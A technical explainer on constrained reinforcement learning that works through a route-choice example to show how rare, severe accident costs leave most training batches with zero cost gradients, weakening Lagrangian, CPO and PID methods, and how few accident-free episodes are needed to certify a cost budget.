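# Rare catastrophic costs and vanishing constraint gradients in reinforcement learning

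## Limits on expected cost and how a policy is trained to keep them

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts so that actions with good results become more likely. When some outcomes are harmful, engineers often measure the harm separately as a cost and require the average cost to stay under a fixed limit. The system learns about cost only from the runs collected during training. If the harm is a severe accident that happens once in many thousands of runs, the measured cost is zero in nearly all of the data, and training proceeds as if there were no limit. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) describes the wider difficulty. Liu and Feng note that self-driving cars as safe as human drivers would average about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, and that the rarer an event is, the noisier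 the estimates used for learning become.

### The constrained problem

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. It is usually a neural network whose parameters, θ, determine the probability of each available action. An episode is one complete run of the policy in its environment. Each step yields a reward and a cost, which is zero unless a violation occurs. $R(\tau)$ and $C(\tau)$ are the total reward and total cost of an episode τ, and $J_R$ and $J_C$ are their expected values under the policy.

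A constrained Markov decision process consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward function, a cost function and a budget $d$. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) The task is to

$$\text{maximise } J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) \le d.$$

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) states the problem in this form, allowing several costs with a limit on each. It also discounts later rewards and costs by a factor γ per step, which makes no difference to the example below.

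The budget limits average cost, $J_C$, which is the same for a policy that incurs a cost of 0.1 in every episode and one that incurs 10,000 in one episode out of 100,000. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lists other notions of safety, including a cap on the probability of any violation and a requirement that the system never leave a safe set of states. Expected cost is the most common choice, partly because it has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so the same methods can handle both.

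A small example makes the arithmetic visible. A policy chooses between a slow route and a fast one. The fast route brings 1 extra reward, and with probability 1 in 10,000 it causes an accident of cost 10,000. The slow route is free of accidents. The policy takes the fast route with probability $q$, the budget is 0.1, and each training update draws on a batch of 1,000 episodes. Then

$$J_R = q, \qquad J_C = q \times \tfrac{1}{10{,}000} \times 10{,}000 = q.$$

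Without a limit, the best policy has $q = 1$ and an expected cost of 1, ten times the budget. The best policy within the limit has $q = 0.1$, so it takes the fast route in one episode out of ten and has an accident in one out of 100,000. It is normal for the best policy in these problems to choose randomly between actions, since often only a mix of actions can bring the average cost exactly to the limit.

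### The gradient of expected cost

To bring $J_C$ down, training has to find out which way $J_C$ moves when θ moves. Let $p_\theta(\tau)$ be the probability of episode τ under the policy. Then

$$\nabla J_C = \sum_\tau C(\tau)\,\nabla p_\theta(\tau) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,C(\tau)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,C(\tau)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)\,\big].$$

The middle step uses the identity $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$. The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of its starting state, actions and transitions, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. Only the action terms depend on θ, so $\nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)$ is the sum of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ over the steps of the episode, where $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the policy's probability of taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$.

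This is the score-function gradient. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) traces it through several literatures, where it has different names. In reinforcement learning it is usually called REINFORCE, a name Williams introduced in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (1992). He proved there that the average update follows the true gradient.

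The score, $\nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)$, is the direction in parameter space that would make the actions of this episode more probable, and the cost is the weight on that direction. A high-cost episode moves the policy strongly away from the actions taken in it. An episode with zero cost contributes nothing to the gradient, even if its actions were reckless.

In practice training replaces the expectation by an average over a batch of $N$ episodes:

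$$\hat J_C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N C(\tau_i), \qquad \hat g_C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N C(\tau_i)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(\tau_i).$$

Both estimates are unbiased. As *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains, this means that their average over all the batches the current policy might produce equals the true gradient, but the estimate from any one batch can differ from it.

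In the route example, the parameter can be $q$ itself. Williams gives the score of a two-way choice as $1/q$ when the policy takes the fast route and $-1/(1-q)$ when it takes the slow one. An accident episode has probability $q/10{,}000$ and contributes $10{,}000/q$ to the gradient estimate. The product is 1, which is the correct gradient because $J_C = q$. Every other episode contributes zero. At $q = 0.1$, the whole gradient comes from, on average, one episode in 100,000, which contributes 100,000. The accident probability does not appear in the estimator, which is normally convenient because nobody has to know it. It affects the estimate only through how often accidents occur in the batch.

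### The Lagrangian method

The most widely used way to impose the budget turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one with an adjustable penalty. It introduces a multiplier λ, zero or more, and the function

$$L(\theta, \lambda) = J_R(\theta) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\theta) - d\big).$$

The policy climbs $L$ while λ descends it. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy for $N$ episodes and record actions, rewards and costs.
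2. Compute $\hat J_C$, $\hat g_C$ and the matching gradient for reward, $\hat g_R$.
3. Move the policy: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(\hat g_R - \lambda\,\hat g_C)$, where α is the step size.
4. Move the multiplier: $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_C - d)\big)$, where η is its own step size.

If the measured cost exceeds the budget, λ rises and cost weighs more in the next policy update. If it is under budget, λ falls, but never below zero, because a negative multiplier would reward the policy for incurring cost. Bista aptly calls λ a learned price of constraint violation.

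Why learn the price instead of fixing it? Achiam and colleagues tried fixed penalties on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a circle and incurred cost outside a safe area. With a penalty coefficient of 1 the robot earned its reward and ran up massive costs; with a coefficient of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. The route example has the same all-or-nothing character. There

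$$L = q - \lambda(q - 0.1) = (1-\lambda)\,q + 0.1\,\lambda.$$

The best response is $q = 1$ for any λ below 1, which gives $L = 1 - 0.9\lambda$, and $q = 0$ for any λ above 1, which gives $L = 0.1\lambda$. The smallest of these best values is 0.1, at λ = 1, and it equals the reward of the best permitted policy. The multiplier at the solution is therefore 1, which means that one more unit of budget would raise the best permitted reward by one unit. At λ = 1, $L$ is the same for every $q$, so only the requirement that the policy use its whole budget determines that $q = 0.1$.

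The two values agree for constrained Markov decision processes in general, a property called zero duality gap. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) cites this property as the reason the Lagrangian method converges to the optimal policy "in the limit of infinite data", a condition that matters a great deal when catastrophes are rare.

Even with perfect measurements, training does not move smoothly toward the solution. Suppose λ starts at 0, the policy has settled at $q = 1$, and η is 0.1. Each update adds 0.09 to λ, so it takes twelve updates before λ passes 1 and $q$ begins to fall. λ keeps rising until $q$ is down to 0.1, and $q$ then overshoots. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes the update of λ as integral control, which reacts to accumulated error and so reacts late.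 In the paper's analysis, damping comes from the curvature of reward and cost. In the route example both are straight lines in $q$, so there is no damping, and with small steps $q$ and λ circle the solution without settling. The paper's remedy adds terms that respond to the current error and to its rate of change.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that both the classical and the improved update still oscillate and break limits, and that a different controller reduces violations by up to 74%. All these controllers change how λ responds to the measured cost and leave the measurement itself unchanged.

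The method also guarantees the limit only once training has converged, so a policy can break it at any point before then. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019) call this the method's major drawback in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*. Still, *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes Lagrangian methods as dominant among approaches that learn without a model of the environment.

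### Cost critics and cost advantages

Weighting every action by the total cost of its episode is crude, because it blames harmless actions along with the one that led to the accident. Most implementations therefore train a cost critic, a learned function that predicts future cost. It comes in two forms: $V_C(s)$, the expected future cost from state $s$ under the current policy, and $Q_C(s,a)$, the expected future cost after taking action $a$ in that state. Their difference is the cost advantage,

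$$A_C(s,a) = Q_C(s,a) - V_C(s),$$

which is positive for an action more costly than the policy's average behaviour in that state and negative for a safer one. With a reward advantage $A_R$ defined in the same way, the Lagrangian method raises the probability of actions for which $A_R - \lambda A_C$ is positive and lowers it where the combination is negative. Subtracting $V_C$ leaves the expected gradient unchanged, since the score averages to zero, and it usually reduces the noise.

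In the route example, $Q_C$ is 1 for the fast route and 0 for the slow one, and $V_C = q$. At $q = 0.1$ the cost advantages are 0.9 and −0.1. Multiplied by the scores, each fast trip contributes 9 to the gradient estimate and each slow trip about 0.11. The average is 1, which is the correct gradient, even if no accident occurs in the batch. An exact critic would therefore remove the difficulty, which is why better critics are among the proposed remedies. But the critic has to learn the fast route's $Q_C$ of 1 from recorded costs, and with few accidents on record its estimate can be badly wrong.

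### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimization (CPO) to keep the policy near the limit throughout training, where the Lagrangian method delivers that only at the end. CPO carries no multiplier over from one update to the next. Each time, it solves a small optimisation problem for the change in parameters, Δ:

$$\text{maximise } \hat g_R^{\top}\Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad (\hat J_C - d) + \hat g_C^{\top}\Delta \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top} H \Delta \le \delta.$$

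The last condition defines a trust region. The matrix $H$ measures how much a parameter update shifts the action probabilities, and δ caps that shift so that the linear approximations of reward and cost remain reasonable. If no step inside the region satisfies the cost condition, CPO takes a recovery step that only lowers cost.

In the route example at $q = 0.05$, with exact values, the cost condition is $-0.05 + \Delta \le 0$, so CPO may raise $q$ by at most 0.05. It stops exactly at the budget, without circling as the Lagrangian method does. Achiam and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a single update can exceed the budget. The bound assumes true expectations, but the algorithm they run estimates $\hat J_C$ and $\hat g_C$ from sampled episodes. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) restates the method and makes explicit that these samples come only from the current policy.

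So CPO and the Lagrangian method use the same two inputs, both of them averages to which only episodes with a violation contribute. A critic spreads the information from those episodes more widely and can retain it from earlier batches, but the information still has to come from an actual violation. In the CPO experiments, Achiam and colleagues also added to the cost a predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state, partly to smooth out sparse costs. The model that predicts this probability also learns from experience, so it has the same limitation.

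None of this causes trouble on the tasks that made these methods well known. In the CPO experiments, every visit to an unsafe state costs 1, and a robot that strays even slightly incurs cost repeatedly within an episode. Stooke and colleagues illustrate their controller on a task with a cost limit of 200. A policy anywhere near such a limit produces many violations in every batch, so the estimates draw on many examples. In the route example, by contrast, the budget is 0.1, an accident costs 10,000, and a batch of 1,000 episodes will usually contain no accident even if the policy takes the fast route every time.

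## Why most batches give a zero cost estimate and a zero gradient

When a batch contains no accident, its cost and gradient estimates are both exactly zero. Researchers call this a vanishing gradient, but the term covers several situations that need different remedies.

Sometimes the true gradient is small. This is what "vanishing gradient" usually means in deep learning, where a signal can shrink as it passes back through many layers. In constrained training, it happens when the policy's parameters barely affect expected cost, for instance because the accident is both rare and mild. Ignoring such a gradient during training does little harm.

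Sometimes the true gradient is sizeable, but its estimate from a batch is zero because none of the episodes incurred a cost. More episodes, or better-chosen ones, would help, because a perfect estimate would clearly show which way to move the policy.

And sometimes the objective is exactly flat. If accidents happen in fewer than 5% of episodes, the 95th percentile of cost is zero for every policy, so a limit on that percentile has no gradient however much data training collects. (Some limits on the worst outcomes have the same defect.)

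The expected cost still varies with the policy, and its gradient is not small if the accident is severe enough, but most batches give a gradient estimate of zero.

### One batch of the route example

A neural network usually outputs an unbounded number θ, called a logit, which a logistic function converts to the probability $q = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Since $J_C = q$, the true gradient of expected cost with respect to θ is the slope of this function, $q(1-q)$, which is 0.25 at $q = 0.5$. At this $q$, the score of a fast trip is $1-q = 0.5$ and that of a slow trip is $-q = -0.5$.

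At $q = 0.5$ the expected cost is 0.5, five times the budget. An episode ends in an accident with probability 1 in 20,000, so the chance that a batch of 1,000 episodes contains no accident is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{20{,}000}\right)^{1000} \approx e^{-0.05} \approx 0.951.$$

In these batches $\hat J_C = 0$ and $\hat g_C = 0$. About 4.8% of batches contain one accident and give $\hat J_C = 10{,}000/1{,}000 = 10$ and $\hat g_C = 10{,}000 \times 0.5/1{,}000 = 5$, where the true values are 0.5 and 0.25. Roughly one batch in a thousand contains two or more accidents. The estimates are correct on average, but each batch gives either zero or at least 20 times the true value.

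The true reward gradient is also 0.25, but a single batch estimates it to within about 0.008. When a batch contains no catastrophe, its cost gradient estimate is zero, so the update follows the reward gradient alone and moves the policy towards the fast route. With a step size of 1, twenty such batches in a row raise $q$ from 0.5 to about 0.94.

CPO does no better. In a quiet batch its cost condition is $-0.1 + 0 \cdot \Delta \le 0$, which every step Δ satisfies, so CPO takes the largest reward step that the trust region allows, about 0.28 for a typical trust region (δ = 0.01). After an accident the condition is $9.9 + 5\Delta \le 0$, which requires θ to fall by about 2, but the trust region limits the recovery step to the same 0.28. At $q = 0.5$ there are about twenty quiet batches for every batch with an accident, so θ takes about twenty steps up for each step down. The policy violates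 the constraint the whole time and ends up close to where it would have gone without a budget.

### What happens to the multiplier

In the Lagrangian method, λ should rise when the policy exceeds its cost budget, and the higher λ should then push the policy toward lower cost. When accidents are rare, both steps fail in most batches.

Suppose λ starts at 0. In a quiet batch the measured cost is 0.1 below budget, so λ stays at 0. At $q = 0.5$ the first accident takes about 20 batches (20,000 episodes) on average, and the policy is five times over budget throughout. That accident raises λ by $9.9\eta$. Each quiet batch afterwards lowers it by $0.1\eta$, so 99 quiet batches undo one accident.

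The updates to λ are correct on average. At $q = 0.5$, λ rises by an average of $0.4\eta$ per batch, which is η times the true excess over the budget. At $q = 0.1$, one batch in a hundred contains an accident, and the increases and decreases in λ cancel on average, as they should for a policy that exactly meets its budget.

The policy update is $\hat g_R - \lambda \hat g_C$. In a batch without accidents, $\hat g_C$ is zero, so the policy takes the same step towards the fast route whether λ is 0 or 1,000. If the algorithm updates the policy before the multiplier, as the basic version does, the first accident has no effect on the policy. λ is still 0 when the algorithm uses that accident's cost gradient, and by the time λ is positive, the next batch has a zero cost gradient again.

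*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) gives an extreme example of this failure. The policy trains on episodes simulated by a learned model, while real episodes set the multiplier λ. A safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, an unsafe action has reward 1 and cost 1, and the budget is zero. The model has never recorded the unsafe event and predicts zero cost for both actions. The real episodes reveal the violation every time, so λ rises by a fixed amount at each update and grows without limit. The policy keeps choosing the unsafe action because its predicted penalty is zero however large λ becomes. In the route example, about one batch in twenty does give a nonzero constraint gradient, but in the other nineteen the gradient is zero and raising λ doesn't change it.

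When an accident occurs while the multiplier is positive, the resulting correction is very large. With λ = 1 and a step size of 1, a single accident at $q = 0.5$ lowers θ by 4.75, and $q$ drops below 0.01. The reward gradient is tiny there, so it takes more than 100 accident-free batches for $q$ to return to 0.5. A smaller step size reduces these swings but also slows all other learning.

Some methods reduce the penalty for exceeding a cost limit when recent data contain no breaches. In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) apply a penalty, with weight λ, to every episode whose total cost exceeds the limit. They prove that the optimal policy meets the limit on expected cost if the weight is large enough, and in the route example their bound is 10. To avoid excessive caution, one of their training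 algorithms multiplies the weight by 0.95 whenever the most recent few episodes contain no breach. Starting from 10, the weight falls below 1 after 45 checks without a breach, and below 1 the optimal policy always takes the fast route. A breach stops the decline for that check but does not raise the weight again. The policy's protection therefore depends on the minimum weight that the designers set, and the theorem does not guarantee that the policy will meet the limit if that minimum is too low.

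### Whether PID control helps

Stooke and colleagues' PID controller, which damps the oscillations of the Lagrangian method, might seem a natural remedy because it responds faster. It computes

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\ K_P\,e + K_I\,I + K_D\,r\big),$$

where $e = \hat J_C - d$ is the current error, $I$ is the accumulated error (never below zero) and $r$ is the rise in measured cost since the previous batch, or zero if it fell. Until the first accident, $e$ is −0.1 and the other two terms are zero, so λ is zero. The rise term is there to anticipate violations by reacting to a climbing cost. Here the measured cost does not climb. It jumps from 0 to 10 in one batch.

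Stooke and colleagues set λ before they update the policy, so even the first accident affects that update. In one of their experiments, $K_P$ is 1, $K_I$ is 0.01 and there is no rise term. With those settings, an accident makes λ jump to 10, and λ returns to 0 in the next quiet batch. They also divide the whole policy update by $1+\lambda$ to keep its size steady, so the accident lowers θ by $(10 \times 5 - 0.25)/11 \approx 4.5$ step sizes. The quiet batches between two accidents raise θ by about 0.25 step sizes each, nearly 5 in total. At $q = 0.5$, the fast response is therefore too weak to stop θ from rising overall. Only the accumulated error, which grows slowly and is what the ordinary Lagrangian method uses, can reverse that rise.

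In practice, Stooke and colleagues also smooth the error with a moving average that keeps 95% of its old value at each update. The smoothing makes the problem worse here, because λ reaches only about 0.5 in the accident batch and then stays positive for dozens of batches without accidents. During those batches it shrinks the reward step slightly, through the division by $1+\lambda$, but cannot reverse it. Increasing $K_I$ is not an easy fix either. When they raised it from 0.001 to 0.1, the multiplier swung between extremes and the robot earned less reward, even though costs in that task were frequent.

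Their experiments could not have exposed the problem because violations were frequent in the tasks they used. A batch held 13,312 time steps and an episode lasted 1,000, so each update used about 13 episodes, which was enough for those tasks. In the route example at $q = 0.5$, fewer than one in a thousand 13-episode batches would contain an accident.

The benefit of PID control is uncertain even when costs are frequent. *Saute RL* (2022) compares it with an ordinary Lagrangian method and reports no significant difference after considerable tuning. On a simulated driving task, PID control had the lower average cost (13.7 against 16.7) but the higher 99th percentile (83 against 64). The newer controller by Zhang and colleagues includes both the classic and the PID updates as special cases, but it too regulates the current measured cost, which is a long series of zeros with an occasional 10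 when accidents are rare.

### How rarity, severity and batch size combine

Let $p$ be the probability of a violation in one episode and $s$ its severity, so that $J_C = ps$. The chance that a batch contains no violation is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-Np}.$$

The cost of one episode has variance $s^2 p(1-p)$. Dividing by $N$, taking the square root and comparing the result with $ps$ gives the relative error of the cost estimate:

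$$\frac{\text{standard error of } \hat J_C}{J_C} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}.$$

Both formulas depend on $Np$, the expected number of violations in a batch. For the route example at $q = 0.5$, they give these figures.

| Episodes per batch | Expected accidents | Chance of no accident | Relative error of estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 95.1% | 447% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 60.7% | 141% |
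| 100,000 | 5 | 0.7% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | practically zero | 14% |

Estimating the cost with a relative error of 10% requires 100 expected accidents, or two million episodes for one update. The gradient estimate has the same relative error because every accident in this example contributes the same amount to it. A batch large enough to contain an accident is therefore still far too small for a good estimate of the gradient. Confidence bounds address the separate question of how much can be ruled out after a run of episodes without accidents.

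Severity drops out of the relative error, which may suggest that it does not matter. It does matter when the expected cost stays fixed. If $ps$ is constant, a more severe violation must be a rarer one, and the standard error of the estimate is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{J_C\, s}{N}}.$$

Three hazards can have the same expected cost of 0.5 but different costs per violation. With batches of 1,000, the standard error of the cost estimate is about 0.22 when a violation costs 100, 2.2 when it costs 10,000 and 22 when it costs 1,000,000. All three use the same amount of the budget, but training can control only the first.

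### Standardised costs lose their severity

Costs of 10,000 next to rewards of 1 are awkward numerically, and a common response is to standardise them: subtract the batch average and divide by the batch's standard deviation. Suppose one episode in a batch has cost $s$ and the other $N-1$ have cost zero. The average is $s/N$ and the standard deviation is $s\sqrt{N-1}/N$, so the standardised cost of the accident is

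$$\frac{s - s/N}{s\sqrt{N-1}/N} = \sqrt{N-1}.$$

Dividing by the batch's standard deviation cancels the severity $s$. In a batch of 1,000 episodes, a single violation has the normalized value 31.6 whether it was a scratched bumper or a death. In a batch with no violations, the standard deviation is zero, and implementations that add a small constant to the denominator return zero for every episode.

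In the route example, standardising shrinks the accident's gradient from 5 to about 0.016, while the standardised reward gradient is 0.5 in every batch. λ would have to reach about 650 for the two to balance on average at $q = 0.5$. Part of that value only reflects the change of units, but λ still rises at a rate set by the raw cost, $0.4\eta$ per batch. With η = 0.1 and $q$ held at 0.5, reaching 650 would take about 16,000 batches.

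Shmueli and Shperberg standardise both reward and cost advantages, so that λ weighs one standard deviation of cost against one of reward. These advantages come from critics, not raw episode costs, and can be informative even when a batch contains no catastrophe. Severity still affects how fast λ rises, because λ is updated using unstandardised costs, but it no longer affects the size of the cost gradient.

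Stooke and colleagues propose another rescaling with a similar effect, which scales the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient. This makes training much less sensitive to the units of reward. In a single batch of the route example, it would shrink the accident's gradient from 5 to 0.25, again whatever the severity. In a batch without an accident, the cost gradient is zero, so the rescaling would divide by zero.

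### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng give the general difficulty its best-known mathematical form. In the version published in 2024, Liu and Feng divide all training data into normal events $A$ and rare, safety-critical events $B$, with ρ the probability of $B$. Let $Y$ be the contribution of one data point to one component of the gradient, and μ the true value of that component. They assume that normal events contribute nothing on average, $\mathbb{E}[Y \cdot 1_A] = 0$, where $1_A$ equals 1 for a normal event and 0 otherwise. Then they compare two estimators:

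$$\tilde\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n Y_i, \qquad \hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n Y_i \cdot 1_B(X_i).$$

Both have the correct average. The second replaces the contribution of every normal event by zero, and its variance is never larger. Under one further assumption the gap is enormous:

$$\text{if } \ \mathbb{E}[Y^2 \cdot 1_B] = \mathbb{E}[Y^2]\cdot\rho, \quad \text{then } \ \mathrm{Var}(\tilde\mu) \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu).$$

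If an event occurs once in a million data points, discarding the normal data would cut the variance at least a millionfold. Liu and Feng conclude that the variance can grow exponentially with rarity, which they measure by the number of zeros in ρ.

The extra assumption is that the size of a gradient contribution does not depend on whether the event was rare. The paper defends this as roughly true early in training, when random initial parameters largely determine the gradient, and describes it as not strictly necessary in practice. The assumption fails for the cost gradient in the route example. There $Y$ is cost times score, and a normal episode has cost zero, so $Y$ is zero throughout $A$. Discarding those episodes therefore leaves $\tilde\mu$ equal to $\hat\mu$ in every batch. The rare events, with ρ = 1/20,000, contribute all of $\mathbb{E}[Y^2]$, whereas under the assumption they would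 contribute only 1/20,000 of it.

Subtracting a baseline from the costs hardly changes this. If training subtracts the average cost of 0.5 from every episode, episodes without accidents contribute small amounts that nearly cancel. Those amounts make up about 0.005% of the mean square, so discarding them would remove almost none of the noise. The noise in this example comes from whether a batch happens to contain an accident.

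The theorem therefore describes a different problem, in which ordinary data adds its own noise, for example from an inaccurate critic or other terms in the same objective. Its assumptions imply that the true gradient is at most $\rho\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[Y^2]}$ (by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). If the typical size of $Y$ stays fixed, the noise of the full estimator hardly changes as events become rarer, but the signal shrinks in proportion to $\rho$. The relative error is then at least about $1/(\rho\sqrt N)$, so a usable estimate requires on the order of $1/\rho^2$ data points, or 400 million when $\rho = 1/20{,}000$. Without the noise from ordinary data, the lower bound falls to about $1/\sqrt{N\rho}$, which matches the route example.

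In their 2022 preprint, Liu and Feng pointed to the shrinking signal-to-noise ratio, which seems to summarize the problem better than exponentially growing variance does. Their remedy is to train only on critical events. This is useful when ordinary episodes are noisy, but dropping episodes that contribute zero achieves nothing. Someone also has to identify the critical events first, and Liu and Feng want these to include near misses.

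They also observe that, in either case, a safer policy has fewer critical events to learn from. At $q = 0.1$, where the route policy meets its budget, 99% of batches are quiet, and reducing the error to 10% takes ten million episodes instead of two million.

### Unbiased estimates and longer training

The gradient estimate is unbiased, so one might object that the many zero gradients don't matter, since the rare large corrections should make up for them over enough batches.

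For plain gradient updates with small enough steps, that is right, because many small steps average the gradient over many batches, which has much the same effect as one very large batch. But reaching a 10% error still takes about 100 accidents while the policy hardly changes. In a simulator this takes computing time, but on real roads it means 100 of the accidents the constraint is meant to prevent.

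A training run may also end before any accident occurs. If the accident is a hundred times rarer and a hundred times as costly, with a probability of one in a million and a cost of 1,000,000, the expected cost is unchanged. But a policy that always takes the fast route then has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 batches, or a million episodes, without an accident. Guarantees based on measured cost do not rule this out. Shmueli and Shperberg prove that the average excess of measured cost over the budget is at most the growth of λ divided by the product of η and the number of updates. In a run without accidents, λ stays at 0 and the measured cost is always below the budget, so the bound holds even though the true cost is ten times the budget.

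The most practical answer to the objection is that few training programs apply the raw estimate. They modify it in ways that reduce the influence of the rare, large gradients that are supposed to make up for the batches where the gradient is zero.

Clipping is the simplest case. A program that clips gradients at 1 shrinks any longer gradient to length 1, and Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, cite GPT-3 and Llama 2 as models trained with that setting. (Both are language models, and the setting comes from their ordinary training, not from safe reinforcement learning.) In the route example at $q = 0.5$, a quiet batch pushes θ up by 0.25 and a clipped accident batch pushes it down by at most 1. The average push is therefore at least

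$$0.951 \times 0.25 - 0.049 \times 1 \approx 0.19,$$

upwards, for any multiplier whatsoever. The upward drift ends only near $q = 0.9$, at nine times the budget. Clipping protects training from the violent swings described above, and in doing so it makes the budget unenforceable.

Adam, the most popular optimiser for neural networks, can also weaken gradients that are large, informative and rare, because it divides each step by the square root of a running average of recent squared gradients. Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019) analyse this effect in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*. In their simplest example, a parameter $x$ lies between −1 and 1. Every third gradient is a number $C$ greater than 2, and the other two are −1. The three add up to a positive number, so gradient descent correctly moves $x$ down to −1. With a suitably short memory, Adam moves it to +1, the worst possible point,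 because it divides the large gradient by almost $C$ while the small ones keep most of their size. They also prove that for any fixed settings within the usual range, there is a problem with random gradients on which Adam fails to reach the optimum, a defect that plain gradient descent does not have.

How far this carries over to real training is disputed. Heilman and Mohanty extend the failure to every fixed setting of Adam's two memory parameters, with gradients no larger than 3, and to variants such as AdamW and Muon. But they also note earlier work showing that if the problem is fixed before the settings are chosen, Adam converges for some settings. *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026) defends the unmodified method, though it states that in general Adam need not reach the exact solution.

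When accidents are rare, the length of Adam's memory matters most. It is set by $\beta_2$, the share of the running average of squared gradients that survives each update. Without momentum, a single accident can move the policy by at most $1/\sqrt{1-\beta_2}$ step sizes, however severe it is. This limit is about 32 for $\beta_2 = 0.999$, a commonly recommended value, and about 4.5 for 0.95, the value used for GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3. Once the last accident has faded from the average, every quiet batch moves the policy by about one step size in the other direction. A $\beta_2$ of 0.999 can work when an accident occurs every 20 batches, but neither value can when one occurs every few thousand.

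### Whether a rare event matters

An event this rare sometimes does deserve little weight. If its expected cost, the probability times the severity, is small, the policy is within its budget and the true gradient would change the policy little. In the route example, an accident of cost 10 would give an expected cost of at most 0.001, so missing it would not be a concern.

With an accident cost of 10,000, the expected cost at $q = 0.5$ is five times the budget, even after accounting for how rare accidents are. Whether 10,000 is too high is a question about the cost function, and a batch without accidents provides no evidence about it.

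A policy can also run for far more episodes in use than in training. Suppose a company trains the route policy on 100,000 episodes and then runs it on ten million trips a year. At $q = 0.5$, the company should expect five accidents in training and may well see only two or three. On the road, it should expect about 500 a year, while the budget allows 100.

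## What a run without violations shows about safety

Suppose the route policy has completed a batch of 1,000 episodes without an accident. If it takes the fast route in 1% of episodes, its expected cost is 0.01, a tenth of the budget, and the constraint is slack. If it takes the fast route in 10% of episodes, its expected cost equals the budget. If it always takes the fast route, its expected cost is ten times the budget. The probabilities of a batch without an accident are 99.9%, 99.0% and 90.5% respectively. In all three cases, the measured cost and the cost gradient for this batch are 0, and so is the multiplier λ if it started at 0.

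Normally an engineer could use the multiplier to tell these cases apart, since at the solution of a constrained problem λ is positive only if the constraint binds. In the route example the correct value is 1. After a run without violations, λ is 0, which is also the correct value for a slack constraint, so the engineer would conclude that the budget is generous. The routes in the log differ, but the engineer could recognize the danger from them only by already knowing how dangerous the fast route is.

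A batch without violations is very weak evidence of safety. If an engineer initially thinks the policy is equally likely to meet its budget exactly or exceed it tenfold, then after 1,000 episodes without a violation, the engineer should still assign a 48% probability to the tenfold excess.

### The rule of three

To find the largest violation probability $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with $N$ quiet episodes, set the chance of such a run, $(1-p)^N$, to 5% and solve:

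$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is −2.996, which is close to −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications, for samples of more than 30 patients.

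For the route policy, 1,000 quiet episodes give an upper bound of 0.003 on the accident probability. At 10,000 per accident, that allows an expected cost of up to 30, which is 300 times the budget. To certify a budget $d$ when a violation costs $s$, the bound $3s/N$ has to fall to $d$, so

$$N \approx \frac{3s}{d} = \frac{3 \times 10{,}000}{0.1} = 300{,}000.$$

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% increases this to about 460,000. The formula also requires a known maximum cost. If that maximum is a million instead of 10,000, the same run without violations gives a bound a hundred times weaker.

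The 300,000 episodes are a minimum, and a policy within budget can easily fail the test. A policy exactly on budget has only a 5% chance of completing them without an accident. One that takes the fast route in 1% of episodes, which puts its accident rate at a tenth of the budget, has a 74% chance. A test that tolerates one accident needs about 474,000 episodes. The engineers have to choose that design beforehand, because extending the test only after seeing an accident gives the policy a second chance that the 95% confidence level does not account for.

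The 95% means that if the true probability is above the bound, a run without violations happens less than 5% of the time. Giving a probability that the policy itself is safe also requires a prior, a distribution over $p$ chosen before any data is collected. Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*, start from a uniform prior and sample episodes until the posterior probability that the policy meets (or breaks) its requirement reaches a chosen level. After $N$ episodes with no violations, the posterior probability that $p$ is below a limit $p_0$ is $1-(1-p_0)^{N+1}$. For the route example, this again gives about 300,000 episodes.

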